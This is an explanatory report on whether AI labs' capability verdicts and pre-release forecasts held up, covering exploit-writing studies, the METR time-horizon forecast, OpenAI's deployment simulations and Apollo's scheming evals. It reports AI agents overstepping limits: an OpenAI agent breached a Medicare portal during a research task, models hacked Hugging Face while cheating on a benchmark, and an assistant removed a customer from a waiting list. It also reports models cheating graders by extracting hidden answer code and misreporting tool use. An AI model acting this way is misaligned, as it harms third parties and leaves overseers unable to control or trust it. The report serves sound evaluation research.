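| Exploits in all six test scenarios, January 2026 | GPT-5.2 | No "plausible chance" of High | The agent, scenarios and automatic checks | The wording is doubtful, but the rating may stand |
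| Two exploits for Firefox's JavaScript engine, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | No advance on Anthropic's most capable model | Published fixes and a test system | No |
| Breach of a Medicare data portal, June 2026 | Internal OpenAI agent, model not named | No match possible | A research question | Cannot tell |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model | GPT-5.6 Sol treated as High | A benchmark task | No |

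### An unknown flaw in SQLite

Google's researchers developed the Project Naptime scaffold into an agent called Big Sleep. Willison reports in *From Naptime to Big Sleep* that in 2024 the agent, running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, found a previously unreported memory error in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Google told SQLite's developers in early October, and they fixed the error the same day. The error was not yet in an official release, so it never affected users, according to the announcement quoted by skybrian in *Project Zero*.

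People played an important part in the agent's discovery of an unknown flaw in heavily tested software. They gave it details of a vulnerability that developers had already fixed and asked it to look for similar ones, which removes much of the ambiguity of an open-ended search. The discovery is therefore weaker evidence than it may suggest of the kind of dangerous capability that Google DeepMind had found no evidence of in Gemini.

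In a passage that Hasnain quotes in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, the Big Sleep team called its results "highly experimental" and thought that a fuzzer made for the target would probably be at least as effective. A fuzzer is a program that feeds software huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks. If an ordinary tool would have done as well, the model added little to what attackers could already do. The case doesn't contradict Google DeepMind's verdict, but it does show that a model of that generation could find flaws outside exercises.

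### The espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group of hackers using its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms a handful of successful break-ins. Anthropic believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out largely without human intervention, and estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself.

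The hackers chose the targets, built the framework that coordinated several copies of Claude, and approved the most important decisions, including what data to keep. In one of Anthropic's two examples of how the work was divided, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. People therefore accounted for about 1% to 14% of the time in each example. These figures leave out the time the hackers spent building the framework, and a few minutes spent approving an attack can matter more than hours of scanning.

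Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account because its report names no victims and includes no prompts, logs or code. In *AI and Security*, the German technology site heise online contrasted a later, fully documented study with "Trust me, bro" reports about Chinese attackers, apparently meaning Anthropic's.

Anthropic's evidence of autonomy also has other possible explanations. Anthropic points to the pace of the requests, which reached several operations per second, far too fast for a person. That pace shows that software was issuing the requests, but not how much of the work needed Claude's judgement. The hackers' framework tracked progress and moved the attack from one stage to the next, and the campaign relied mostly on standard security tools. Claude also took in much more data than it wrote, which is somewhat better evidence because it suggests that Claude was analysing stolen material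 rather than explaining things to a person.

Claude also made mistakes that people had to catch. It sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic called these mistakes an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Claude very likely did much of the work, since Anthropic had the usage records and was reporting misuse of its own product. The 80% to 90% figure is less certain, because Anthropic did not explain how it measured tactical work.

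Anthropic did not name the version of Claude, so nobody can compare the campaign with the verdict in a particular system card. The case doesn't measure uplift either, since state-backed hackers also break into networks without AI. But it counts against any forecast that models would only advise attackers. In cases Anthropic had described a few months earlier, people were still directing the operations.

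The campaign is compatible with the poor results in RAND's first trial, which began the same month. The hackers were professionals with a purpose-built framework, while many of RAND's participants were novices. A model can save an expert team a great deal of work and still be of little use to an amateur, so a verdict about one group is weak evidence about the other.

### Sean Heelan's tests of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5

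Security researcher Sean Heelan ran the study that heise online praised, and he published his code and raw data. For *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026), he built agents on GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 and asked them to write exploits for a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. His own Opus 4.5 agent had found the flaw.

Heelan designed six scenarios with different goals and protections, and an automatic check for success. Agents built on GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 then wrote more than 40 distinct exploits between them by reading code, debugging and trial and error. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios, and Opus 4.5 solved four.

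Heelan gave each agent ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 per run for Opus 4.5. The agents solved most of the challenges in under an hour. The hardest scenario, which combined many protections, took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and 50 million tokens. That run cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the other agents he was running at the same time.

A month earlier, OpenAI had said that GPT-5.2 had no "plausible chance" of reaching its High level in hacking. A model can reach that level by attacking well-defended systems through unknown flaws. GPT-5.2 then wrote working attacks that used an unknown flaw in QuickJS and got past modern protections. The remaining dispute is whether QuickJS counts as a well-defended system.

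Heelan estimates that QuickJS is at least ten times less complex than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, and he warns that exploiting it does not prove that a model could exploit them. He also points out that the exploits relied on known gaps in the protections rather than new ways to break them. This limitation matters less, because human exploit developers usually rely on the same gaps.

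A model could also reach OpenAI's High level by giving meaningful help with complex and stealthy intrusions, but this ability remained largely untested. Heelan's agents could retry freely on a private copy of the software, and he thought his experiments provided less information about work in a live network, where one mistake can end the operation.

Heelan's results make the claim of "no plausible chance" hard to defend, though they do not show that GPT-5.2 had High capability. Within weeks, one researcher with a modest budget showed that the model could do much of what the definition describes. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative* (2026) reports that on 5 February 2026 OpenAI announced its first High rating in hacking, for a newer model.

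For Opus 4.5, the verdicts described earlier concern biological weapons and AI research, so Heelan's exploits do not contradict them.

### Exploits for flaws with published fixes

Attackers often exploit a flaw after the software's maker has published a fix, because many devices have not yet installed the fix and it shows where the flaw was. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Anthropic's models could do this. The researchers gave the models fixes for 18 flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. They switched off the models' safeguards and gave each model three tries per flaw.

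A model first had to trigger the flaw and cause a crash, then turn it into a working exploit. A dash in the table means Anthropic gave no figure.

| Model | Firefox flaws triggered, of 18 | Firefox exploits | Windows flaws triggered, of 21 | Windows exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 1 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |

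Claude Opus 4.6 also built one Firefox exploit. Mythos Preview did far better than the public models, building eight Windows exploits at a cost of about $2,000 each. In several tries, Opus 4.8 came close to a full Windows exploit but could not put the parts together.

These results fit Anthropic's verdict on Opus 4.8 but don't independently confirm it, because Anthropic ran both sets of tests. Ordinary customers could do less than the results suggest, since they use the models with safeguards on. The Firefox tests used the browser's JavaScript engine by itself, so an attacker would have had to do more work to take over a computer.

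Opus 4.5 built no exploits in Anthropic's study but had solved four of Heelan's six scenarios. Part of the difference is due to the targets, since Firefox's engine is much more complex than QuickJS. But Heelan also allowed ten times as many tokens per run and more than three times as many runs. A reader who saw only Anthropic's result could easily have concluded that Opus 4.5 could not write this kind of exploit. Xiao and colleagues themselves wrote that, with enough time and a good enough harness, producing such exploits "has likely been possible for a while".

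Newer public models soon succeeded on harder targets. In *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit*, Mohan Pedhapati of the security company Hacktron reported that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra built an exploit for the part of Chrome that displays web pages, with only "limited nudges" from him. He considered it a huge jump from Claude Opus 4.6, which he had tested three months earlier. Hacktron works with OpenAI, so he was not a neutral tester, but his result agrees with OpenAI's verdict, since OpenAI already treated GPT-5.6 as High in hacking.

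### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then retrieved both public and non-public files from the Medicare website.

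OpenAI's security team recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and notified the Australian government on 10 September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or login details. When the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September, he also said there was no evidence so far of access to personal information (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). But he called the situation "unacceptable" and criticised how long OpenAI had taken to report it.

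Four days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and confirmed that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet then reviewed the government's response. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concluded that the incident's immediate effects mattered less than what it revealed about the country's preparedness.

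Outsiders cannot identify any published verdict that the breach contradicts, because the public accounts do not name the model and the agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. One success against a statistics website also does not show that the agent could get into a well-defended system, especially since it had just failed elsewhere.

The breach is more informative about the agent's behaviour. OpenAI had given it an ordinary research question, and it responded by breaking into a government system. Most tests that labs use to judge hacking ability measure how far a model gets when instructed to attack something, so they cannot reveal that an agent would do so without being told to.

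### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is something a model can do when it tries. A tendency is how likely it is to try in a given situation. An incident in which an agent attacks a system without instructions requires both, so the chance of one during a task is

P(incident) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

A count of incidents can't show how good a model is at hacking, because it also depends on how often the model tries. Suppose that one model attempts a break-in during 1 in 100,000 tasks and succeeds half the time, while another attempts one during 1 in 100 tasks and succeeds once in 2,000 attempts. Both would cause five incidents per million tasks, but the first is much better at hacking, so their capability verdicts should be very different.

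Some incidents show a tendency to overstep limits but little skill. In August 2026, Australia's signals intelligence agency discussed an AI assistant that had booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the rules allowed (ASD, 2026). The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's approval. This would not raise a model's hacking rating, but the same tendency in a more skilled agent could do serious damage.

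The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, required much more skill. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had hacked the company while trying to cheat on a hacking benchmark. The models used at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that this ability should not have surprised anyone, though the details would have been hard to predict.

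Epoch AI drew its evidence from earlier tests. AISI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a simulated company network. Irregular had reported that the same model discovered several previously unknown flaws in real products, including widely used software and mobile devices, while attempting one of Irregular's benchmarks. These findings and OpenAI's own High rating for GPT-5.6 support Epoch AI's argument. The incident was therefore consistent with the capability verdict. The tests had not established how often the models would attack a real company to improve a benchmark score.

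There had been some warning of that too. According to Epoch AI, AISI had described a model that was mistakenly given an impossible hacking challenge. The model tried to get into the testing system itself, which set off a security alert.

An attack that nobody told a model to carry out can still contradict a capability verdict. If a developer had said that a model could not find and exploit unknown flaws, and the model then did so without help, the verdict would be wrong regardless of why it did so. Such an attack might also reveal an ability that evaluators had not thought to test. But the Hugging Face case would be hard to use as evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol alone, because a stronger model also took part and Epoch AI's account does not separate their contributions.

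A model's tendencies can also hide its capabilities. A model that refuses to hack, or gives up early, will cause few incidents even if it is highly skilled. When people direct the attack, as in the espionage campaign, the decision to try is mostly theirs, and the model's tendencies matter mainly because they affect whether it cooperates.

### One success and an unknown number of failures

A single success disproves a verdict that a model "cannot" do something only if the same model succeeded under the conditions the verdict covered. It doesn't disprove "rarely" or "not reliably", and it may not disprove "provides limited help" if people did the difficult part. Few verdicts in these cases were unqualified statements that a model could not do something, which is one reason such dramatic events overturned so little.

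Case reports also cannot provide a success rate, because they seldom include the number of failed attempts. Xiao and colleagues ran three models 50 times on each of the 18 Firefox flaws. Mythos Preview triggered seven of the flaws in all 50 runs, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one. A report of a single crash could have come from any of the three models, so it would not have shown that Mythos Preview was much more reliable.

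Failed attacks usually leave little to report. In September 2026, the research lab Transluce found that agents apparently from OpenAI had attempted a simple hack of a US Department of Education website. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the attempt failed and that the department found no effect on its systems. The attempt became public only because Transluce came across traces of it on the open web. Collections of known incidents therefore tend to make agents look more successful than they are.

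A model's successes can also go unnoticed. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had rated two further incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. Criminals have even less reason than OpenAI to publicise what a model did for them.

Heelan urged AI companies and government institutes to test models on hard, real targets such as Firefox and the Linux kernel, and to publish how many tokens they used and how many exploits they got. He argued that a result of zero exploits would be acceptable as long as the number of tokens was very large. Such a result would record the failures that case reports leave out, and would support a rule-out much better than a low score on old or artificial flaws.

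## Forecasts made before release and checked afterwards

Incident reports and retests share a weakness as evidence of reliability, because someone usually chose each case after seeing how it turned out. If a company publishes 40 verdicts and 36 are right, the error rate is 10%, but readers can't work that out from an article that covers only the failures or only the successes.

A forecaster who names a quantity, a date and a scoring method before the result is known cannot quietly redefine success later. Such a forecast also tests what people could have known at the time, whereas in hindsight it is easy to find the one evaluation that would have given a warning.

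### METR's forecast for OpenAI

In November 2025, METR measured a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR also wanted to know what OpenAI might build over the next six months, because it was worried about two dangers that could arise inside a company before any release: AI that made AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and "rogue replication", in which an AI system acquires and keeps the resources to run without human help.

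METR's extrapolation amounts to

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀ × 2^((*t* + 60) / *d*)

where *h*₀ is the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, *t* is the number of days since its release, and *d* is the number of days in which time horizons double. The extra 60 days allow for the possibility that OpenAI was already using similarly capable models internally before the release.

Because *h*₀ and *d* are both uncertain, METR used a bootstrap, resampling its data many times and repeating the calculation for each sample. Some samples combined a high starting point with fast growth. As its worst case for each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile, which only one sample in forty exceeded. The worst case for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes.

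The worst case was well above what extrapolating a simple trend would have given. A time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes would grow to about 5.5 hours by the end of April if it doubled every seven months, and to about 9.4 hours if it doubled every four months. METR's original research on time horizons had discussed both trends.

METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, and judged that even 20 hours would be too low for either danger. Part of its argument about research speed was that if people have to review an AI system's code, and reviewing takes more than a tenth of the time that writing it would have taken, the work cannot become ten times faster. METR also expected agents to do worse in messy real situations than in its tests. Earlier agents had solved hour-long programming tasks but made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

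In its forecast, METR assumed there would be no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough or especially large increase in computing power. That was reasonable, but it made the forecast harder to refute, because METR could have blamed a failure on a breakthrough. METR also relied on unverified assurances from OpenAI, including that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically.

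### How the forecast turned out

The table compares METR's later estimates with the worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes. The first three models test the forecast directly, because OpenAI released them before the end of April 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Share of worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 h 34 min | 49% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 6 h 30 min | 48% |
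| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5 h 42 min | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 89% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | At least 16 h | At least 119% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | About 11 h 20 min | 84% |

The forecast held for all three OpenAI models, and the highest estimate was about half the worst case. GPT-5.5 is missing from the comparison because METR still had no estimate for it in May.

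The comparison is slightly unfair to the forecast, because METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January. On the new tasks, the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 57 minutes. Raising the forecast's worst case by the same proportion gives about 19.6 hours, and GPT-5.2 reached a third of that. This adjustment is rough, because the new tasks changed some models' time horizons more than others.

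OpenAI's released models stayed close to the slower of the two trends. If time horizons had doubled every seven months from 3 hours 57 minutes, they would have reached about 5.9 hours in March, when GPT-5.4's was measured at 5.7 hours. This supports the underlying trend better than the fact that no model exceeded the worst case, but it is only one comparison.

The result depends on whether cheating counts as success. In its forecast, METR counted attempts that exploited the grader as failures, so the fair comparison uses the same rule. An AI-generated news article credited to Smith puts GPT-5.4 at about 5.7 hours under this rule. The article's figure rises to about 13 hours if cheating counts as success, which is barely below the original worst case.

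The forecast also covered models that OpenAI had not yet released, which outsiders could not test in April. The best available substitute may be GPT-5.6 Sol, for which METR (2026) published its evaluation on 26 June. If OpenAI had an equally capable model 60 days before that, it had one on 27 April, just inside the forecast period.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with its ReAct scaffold. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated three time horizons:

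| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Its standard method puts the model below the worst case, but the interval extends well above the worst case. The forecast therefore held for the released models METR measured, but its accuracy for OpenAI's internal models is still unknown.

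### Results from another developer

METR first estimated a time horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours. That was above the forecast's worst case, but the forecast was about OpenAI's models and Anthropic made this one, so the result could not test it. After METR corrected its curve-fitting in March, the estimate fell to just under 12 hours, below the worst case. Anyone who had used the first estimate to declare the forecast wrong would have had to reverse that judgement because of the correction alone.

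The forecast covered only what OpenAI would reach by April, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows the danger of applying it to the whole industry. That model had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, the most that METR could then measure reliably. This was above the forecast's original worst case, though possibly below the adjusted one of 19.6 hours.

METR might also have struggled to detect a failure with its original tasks. In November, it estimated the longest time horizon those tasks could measure by considering a hypothetical agent that matched the best result so far on each task. That agent's horizon was about 10 hours, or about 15.5 hours when seven problematic tasks were excluded. METR did not treat these figures as a hard limit, but they suggest that the original tasks might not have clearly distinguished a 13-hour horizon from a much longer one.

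Errors in the human completion times affect the growth rate of time horizons less than they affect individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

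Such an error would affect the forecast and the later measurements about equally, so it would not change the score much. It matters more for METR's claim that 20 hours is still safe. If the true horizons were 2.3 times as long, the worst case would be about 31 hours instead of 13, which is above that limit.

Another forecast from METR's staff seemed to fail much sooner. In early 2026, a researcher there abandoned a forecast for the end of the year as too low, arguing in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that it was "no longer very plausible" that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks by then. The researcher now guessed that agents would succeed half the time on tasks of over 100 hours, but warned that METR might struggle to create tasks that could measure this. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are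 improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure, so the new guess may be hard to score.

### OpenAI's predictions of misbehaviour

OpenAI has tested a larger set of predictions, though they concern its models' behaviour rather than their capabilities. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues estimated how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, made-up facts and lies about using tools.

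The researchers take real conversations between people and an older model, remove identifying information, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counts how many replies show each kind of misbehaviour. If it flags 20 replies in 100,000, the researchers predict that rate for the released model. After release, they check the prediction by applying the same grader to real conversations with the new model.

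The researchers registered their hypotheses and first predictions on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new predictions on 20 April, before anyone on the team had looked at the results.

The main hypothesis was that the simulation would beat a very simple rule, which predicted that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Williams and colleagues scored each prediction with

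loss(*p*) = −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

where *p* is the predicted rate, *N* is the number of replies checked after release, and *K* is the number showing the misbehaviour. A lower loss is better. The formula penalises a forecaster heavily for predicting that something will almost never happen when it happens fairly often.

By this measure, the simulation did better than the simple rule in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The difference was not statistically significant, so the study did not support its main hypothesis. Made-up facts added the most to the simulation's average loss. The simulation predicted 127 cases per 100,000 replies, while the previous model's rate was 268 and the actual rate was 322. Without this category, the simulation would have had a lower average loss than the simple rule.

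While checking their work, the researchers found that they had entered the previous model's rate for made-up facts as 74 instead of 268, which made the simple rule look worse than it was. With the wrong number, the simulation had the better average, though again not significantly. The researchers had registered their numbers and published each version of the analysis, so readers can see how much this correction mattered.

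Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual tests for disallowed content, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The simulation gave better estimates in 6 of 9 categories. The *p*-value in the final analysis was 0.047, just below the usual cutoff of 0.05, but they do not treat this as confirmation because they had corrected the analysis after seeing the results. The March predictions did better in 7 of 9 categories, with a *p*-value of 0.13.

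The simulation beat the simple rule in 8 of 11 categories where misbehaviour rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of 9 where they changed less. This is encouraging because large changes matter most to developers, but they have to decide how much to trust a prediction before knowing which rates will change a lot.

Nine of the 11 individual predictions for disallowed content were within a factor of two of the actual rate, and the other two were within a factor of four. But eight of the 11 were too low, which is the more dangerous error for a safety forecast.

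The largest miss was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT, such as in how the tools worked. They estimate that the largest error in any category would have been about a factor of 2.5 if the simulation had matched the real environment perfectly.

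### A negative prediction with a stated limit

Williams and colleagues also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour above a certain rate. This prediction resembles a rule-out, but unlike most rule-outs, it includes a calculation of how common a problem could be without the test finding it.

The team checked about 700,000 replies and assumed it would notice any new kind of problem that appeared at least ten times. If that was right, and there were no more than ten new kinds, it had at least a 95% chance of finding every kind that occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. It found none, so the prediction held. The team could still have missed a rarer problem, and Williams and colleagues warn that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

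The assumption about the audit is the weakest part. The main evidence for it is that the same kind of audit, run in hindsight, would have found calculator hacking before OpenAI released GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. Calculator hacking is only one problem, and a fairly common one, so finding it gives little information about how well the audit would catch a subtle problem.

Simulated conversations have an advantage over ordinary tests because models are less likely to recognise them as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from an evaluation, it answered yes for 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would therefore have fewer clues in the simulation.

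Replaying ordinary users' conversations with ChatGPT cannot replace a test of dangerous capabilities. These users seldom ask it to break into a well-defended network, so the replays would reveal little about whether it could.

### Predictions from public conversations

Outside researchers usually cannot see users' private conversations with a company's models. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour in these replies with those in real use.

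The method's predictions fell within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the actual rate 95% of the time, which is a factor of about 11 in either direction. If it predicted 10 cases per 100,000 replies, the actual rate would usually be between about 1 and 110. Because the rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, this is accurate enough to distinguish a very rare problem from a very common one, but not to tell whether a new model is twice as bad as the last.

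For six kinds of misbehaviour that Sheahan and Carroll linked most closely to agents, such as misrepresenting completed work, the errors were on average about 37 times as large as in the other categories. WildChat consists mostly of short conversations without tools, so it contains few situations in which an agent could misbehave in these ways. The 95% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well the method would work for agents, which are also the systems that most worry people who evaluate models' hacking abilities.

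Sheahan and Carroll checked predictions for several older models against OpenAI data on real use that they already had. Their study shows that public conversations contain useful information, but the blinded predictions for GPT-5.4 are stronger evidence of forecasting skill.

### Apollo Research's early-warning tests

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined whether its own early-warning tests had worked. In May 2024, it designed tests of two abilities it thought a model would need for scheming (secretly pursuing goals that conflict with those of its developers or users). Apollo used these tests for its assessment in the GPT-4o system card. In December 2024, it published tests that measured scheming more directly.

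The first ability was reasoning about oneself, and the second was keeping track of what someone else knows. In one task, a model has to write an email containing a particular word, but a filter keeps replacing that word, so the model has to notice the problem and change the filter. In the easy version, the model is told that the filter exists and where to find its list of forbidden words, while the hard version gives no hint.

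Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) compares 22 models' scores on early and later tests, with each model run 100 times per test. The early tests had low to medium predictive power, depending on the analysis. Their easy versions were somewhat useful, but the hard versions were either uninformative or misleading.

An early-warning test should be easier to pass than a test of the danger itself. The hard versions of the early-warning tests for scheming often weren't, because they depended on one unusual insight, such as realising that a filter was changing the model's output. Even very capable models often scored zero, and a developer could have taken those scores as reassurance about scheming when the models had only missed that insight.

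Apollo Research also looked for pairs of thresholds such that no model would reach the scheming threshold without first reaching the early-warning one. Some pairs missed few models, but often only because hardly any models reached the scheming threshold. Apollo concluded that the error rates would be unacceptable when the stakes were high, and recommended testing the dangerous ability directly where possible.

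This finding weakens the reasoning behind Apollo's assessment of GPT-4o but does not show that the assessment was wrong. Apollo made the comparison in hindsight, described it as less rigorous than a published paper, and acknowledged flaws in both sets of tests. The scheming tests measure a model's tendency to scheme as well as its ability to, so a test of ability alone could not have predicted their results perfectly.

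### What these studies show about calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time. METR's forecast is the only one here that gave a probability for a future level of capability, but one successful forecast can't establish calibration. Even if METR's worst cases held only 70% of the time instead of 97.5%, this one would probably still have held. METR could also be right every time by setting its worst cases far too high.

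OpenAI's study tested many more predictions, enough to show that the errors were usually moderate but occasionally very large, and that predictions for disallowed content were mostly too low. But each prediction was a single rate with no range around it, so the results show how accurate the predictions were, not whether the researchers judged their uncertainty correctly. The 20 categories were also not independent, since one fault in the simulation could affect several of them.

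Apollo's study made no numerical forecasts, so it cannot measure calibration. It tested the inference from a low score on one test to a conclusion about a different ability. Many rule-outs depend on the same kind of inference. METR could forecast time horizons accurately and still be wrong at this step, if a time horizon below 20 hours turned out to be enough for one of the dangers METR had in mind.

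## How often verdicts were overturned and how large the gaps were

Later evidence has not clearly overturned any of the thirteen capability verdicts listed earlier. It supports seven of them, sometimes weakly, and leaves four unsettled. The other two are too recent to judge.

| Model and domain | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, autonomy | Upheld | METR later estimated its time horizon at 5.4 minutes, then 3.5 |
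| Gemini 1.0 and 1.5, hacking | Score revised, verdict intact | Naptime raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores, but finding the SQLite flaw took a strong hint |
| GPT-4o, hacking | Score revised, verdict intact | A better agent tripled its score, but only on school-level tasks |
| o1, hacking | Not yet testable | Government institutes tested it before release, and no later retest settles the rating |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, AI research | Upheld | METR's retest moved its time horizon by 7%, to one hour |
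| o3, hacking | Upheld | People using o3 and similar chatbots rarely completed RAND's harder attacks |
| Claude Opus 4, biology | Not yet testable | Anthropic made no negative claim that evidence could contradict |
| GPT-5, biology | Not yet testable | The High label was a precaution, not a finding |
| Claude Opus 4.5, AI research | Upheld | It did no better in Claude Code than in METR's scaffold |
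| GPT-5.2, hacking | Not yet testable | It exploited an unknown flaw, but in a program that may not count as well defended |
| Claude Opus 4.6, AI research | Score revised, verdict intact | METR lowered its time horizon from about 14.5 hours to 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, biology | Too recent to judge | Anthropic published the verdict in September 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, hacking | Too recent to judge | OpenAI published the verdict in November 2026 |

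Later evidence overturned none of the 13 verdicts, but it bears on only 7 of them. The more informative rate is therefore 0 of 7, because the other six were never tested. Seven is a small sample. Even if 35% of all such verdicts were wrong, a random seven would all be correct about 5% of the time. None of the seven concerns biology, so the count doesn't show how reliable biology verdicts are.

The thirteen verdicts are also not a random sample. Seven come from OpenAI, five from Anthropic and one from Google DeepMind. They over-represent well-known models, and each is one of several verdicts the developer reached about that model. Choosing other verdicts from the same system cards could have given a different count.

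### Moving the doubtful cases

The verdict on GPT-5.2 came closest to being overturned. Sean Heelan's exploits made OpenAI's phrase "no plausible chance" hard to defend, although the model may still have been below High. A stricter judge might also count the verdicts on Gemini and GPT-4o as overturned, because both models could do more than their developers' tests had suggested.

A sceptic could instead object to some of the favourable scores. The support for o3 comes from a trial of people using chatbots rather than a retest with a better hacking agent. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the evidence is mostly about software tasks with clear answers. A one-hour time horizon is good evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not do a junior researcher's job, but the 5- and 12-hour horizons of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are weaker evidence that they could not. The next table shows how the rate changes if these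 cases are scored differently.

| Change to the scoring | Overturned, of all 13 | Overturned, of those settled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (0%) | 0 of 7 (0%) |
| GPT-5.2 counts as overturned | 1 (8%) | 1 of 8 (13%) |
| GPT-5.2, Gemini and GPT-4o count as overturned | 3 (23%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| GPT-5.2 counts as overturned; o3, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 count as unsettled | 1 (8%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| All of these changes | 3 (23%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |

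The lower rates are better supported. Counting Gemini as overturned would mean treating a flaw found with expert help as a strong dangerous capability. GPT-4o's high score came from exercises for high-school students. On a more realistic test, AISI's "The Last Ones", it completed an average of only 1.7 of the 32 steps with a budget of 10 million tokens, according to issue 450 of the AI research newsletter *Import AI*. But one disputed case can move the rate from zero to 13%, so the data cannot support a precise figure.

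### How much an upheld verdict proves

A retest that finds nothing new is only as informative as its chance of finding something. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* measures the evidence in a negative result, in bits, as

κ = |log₂[(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]|

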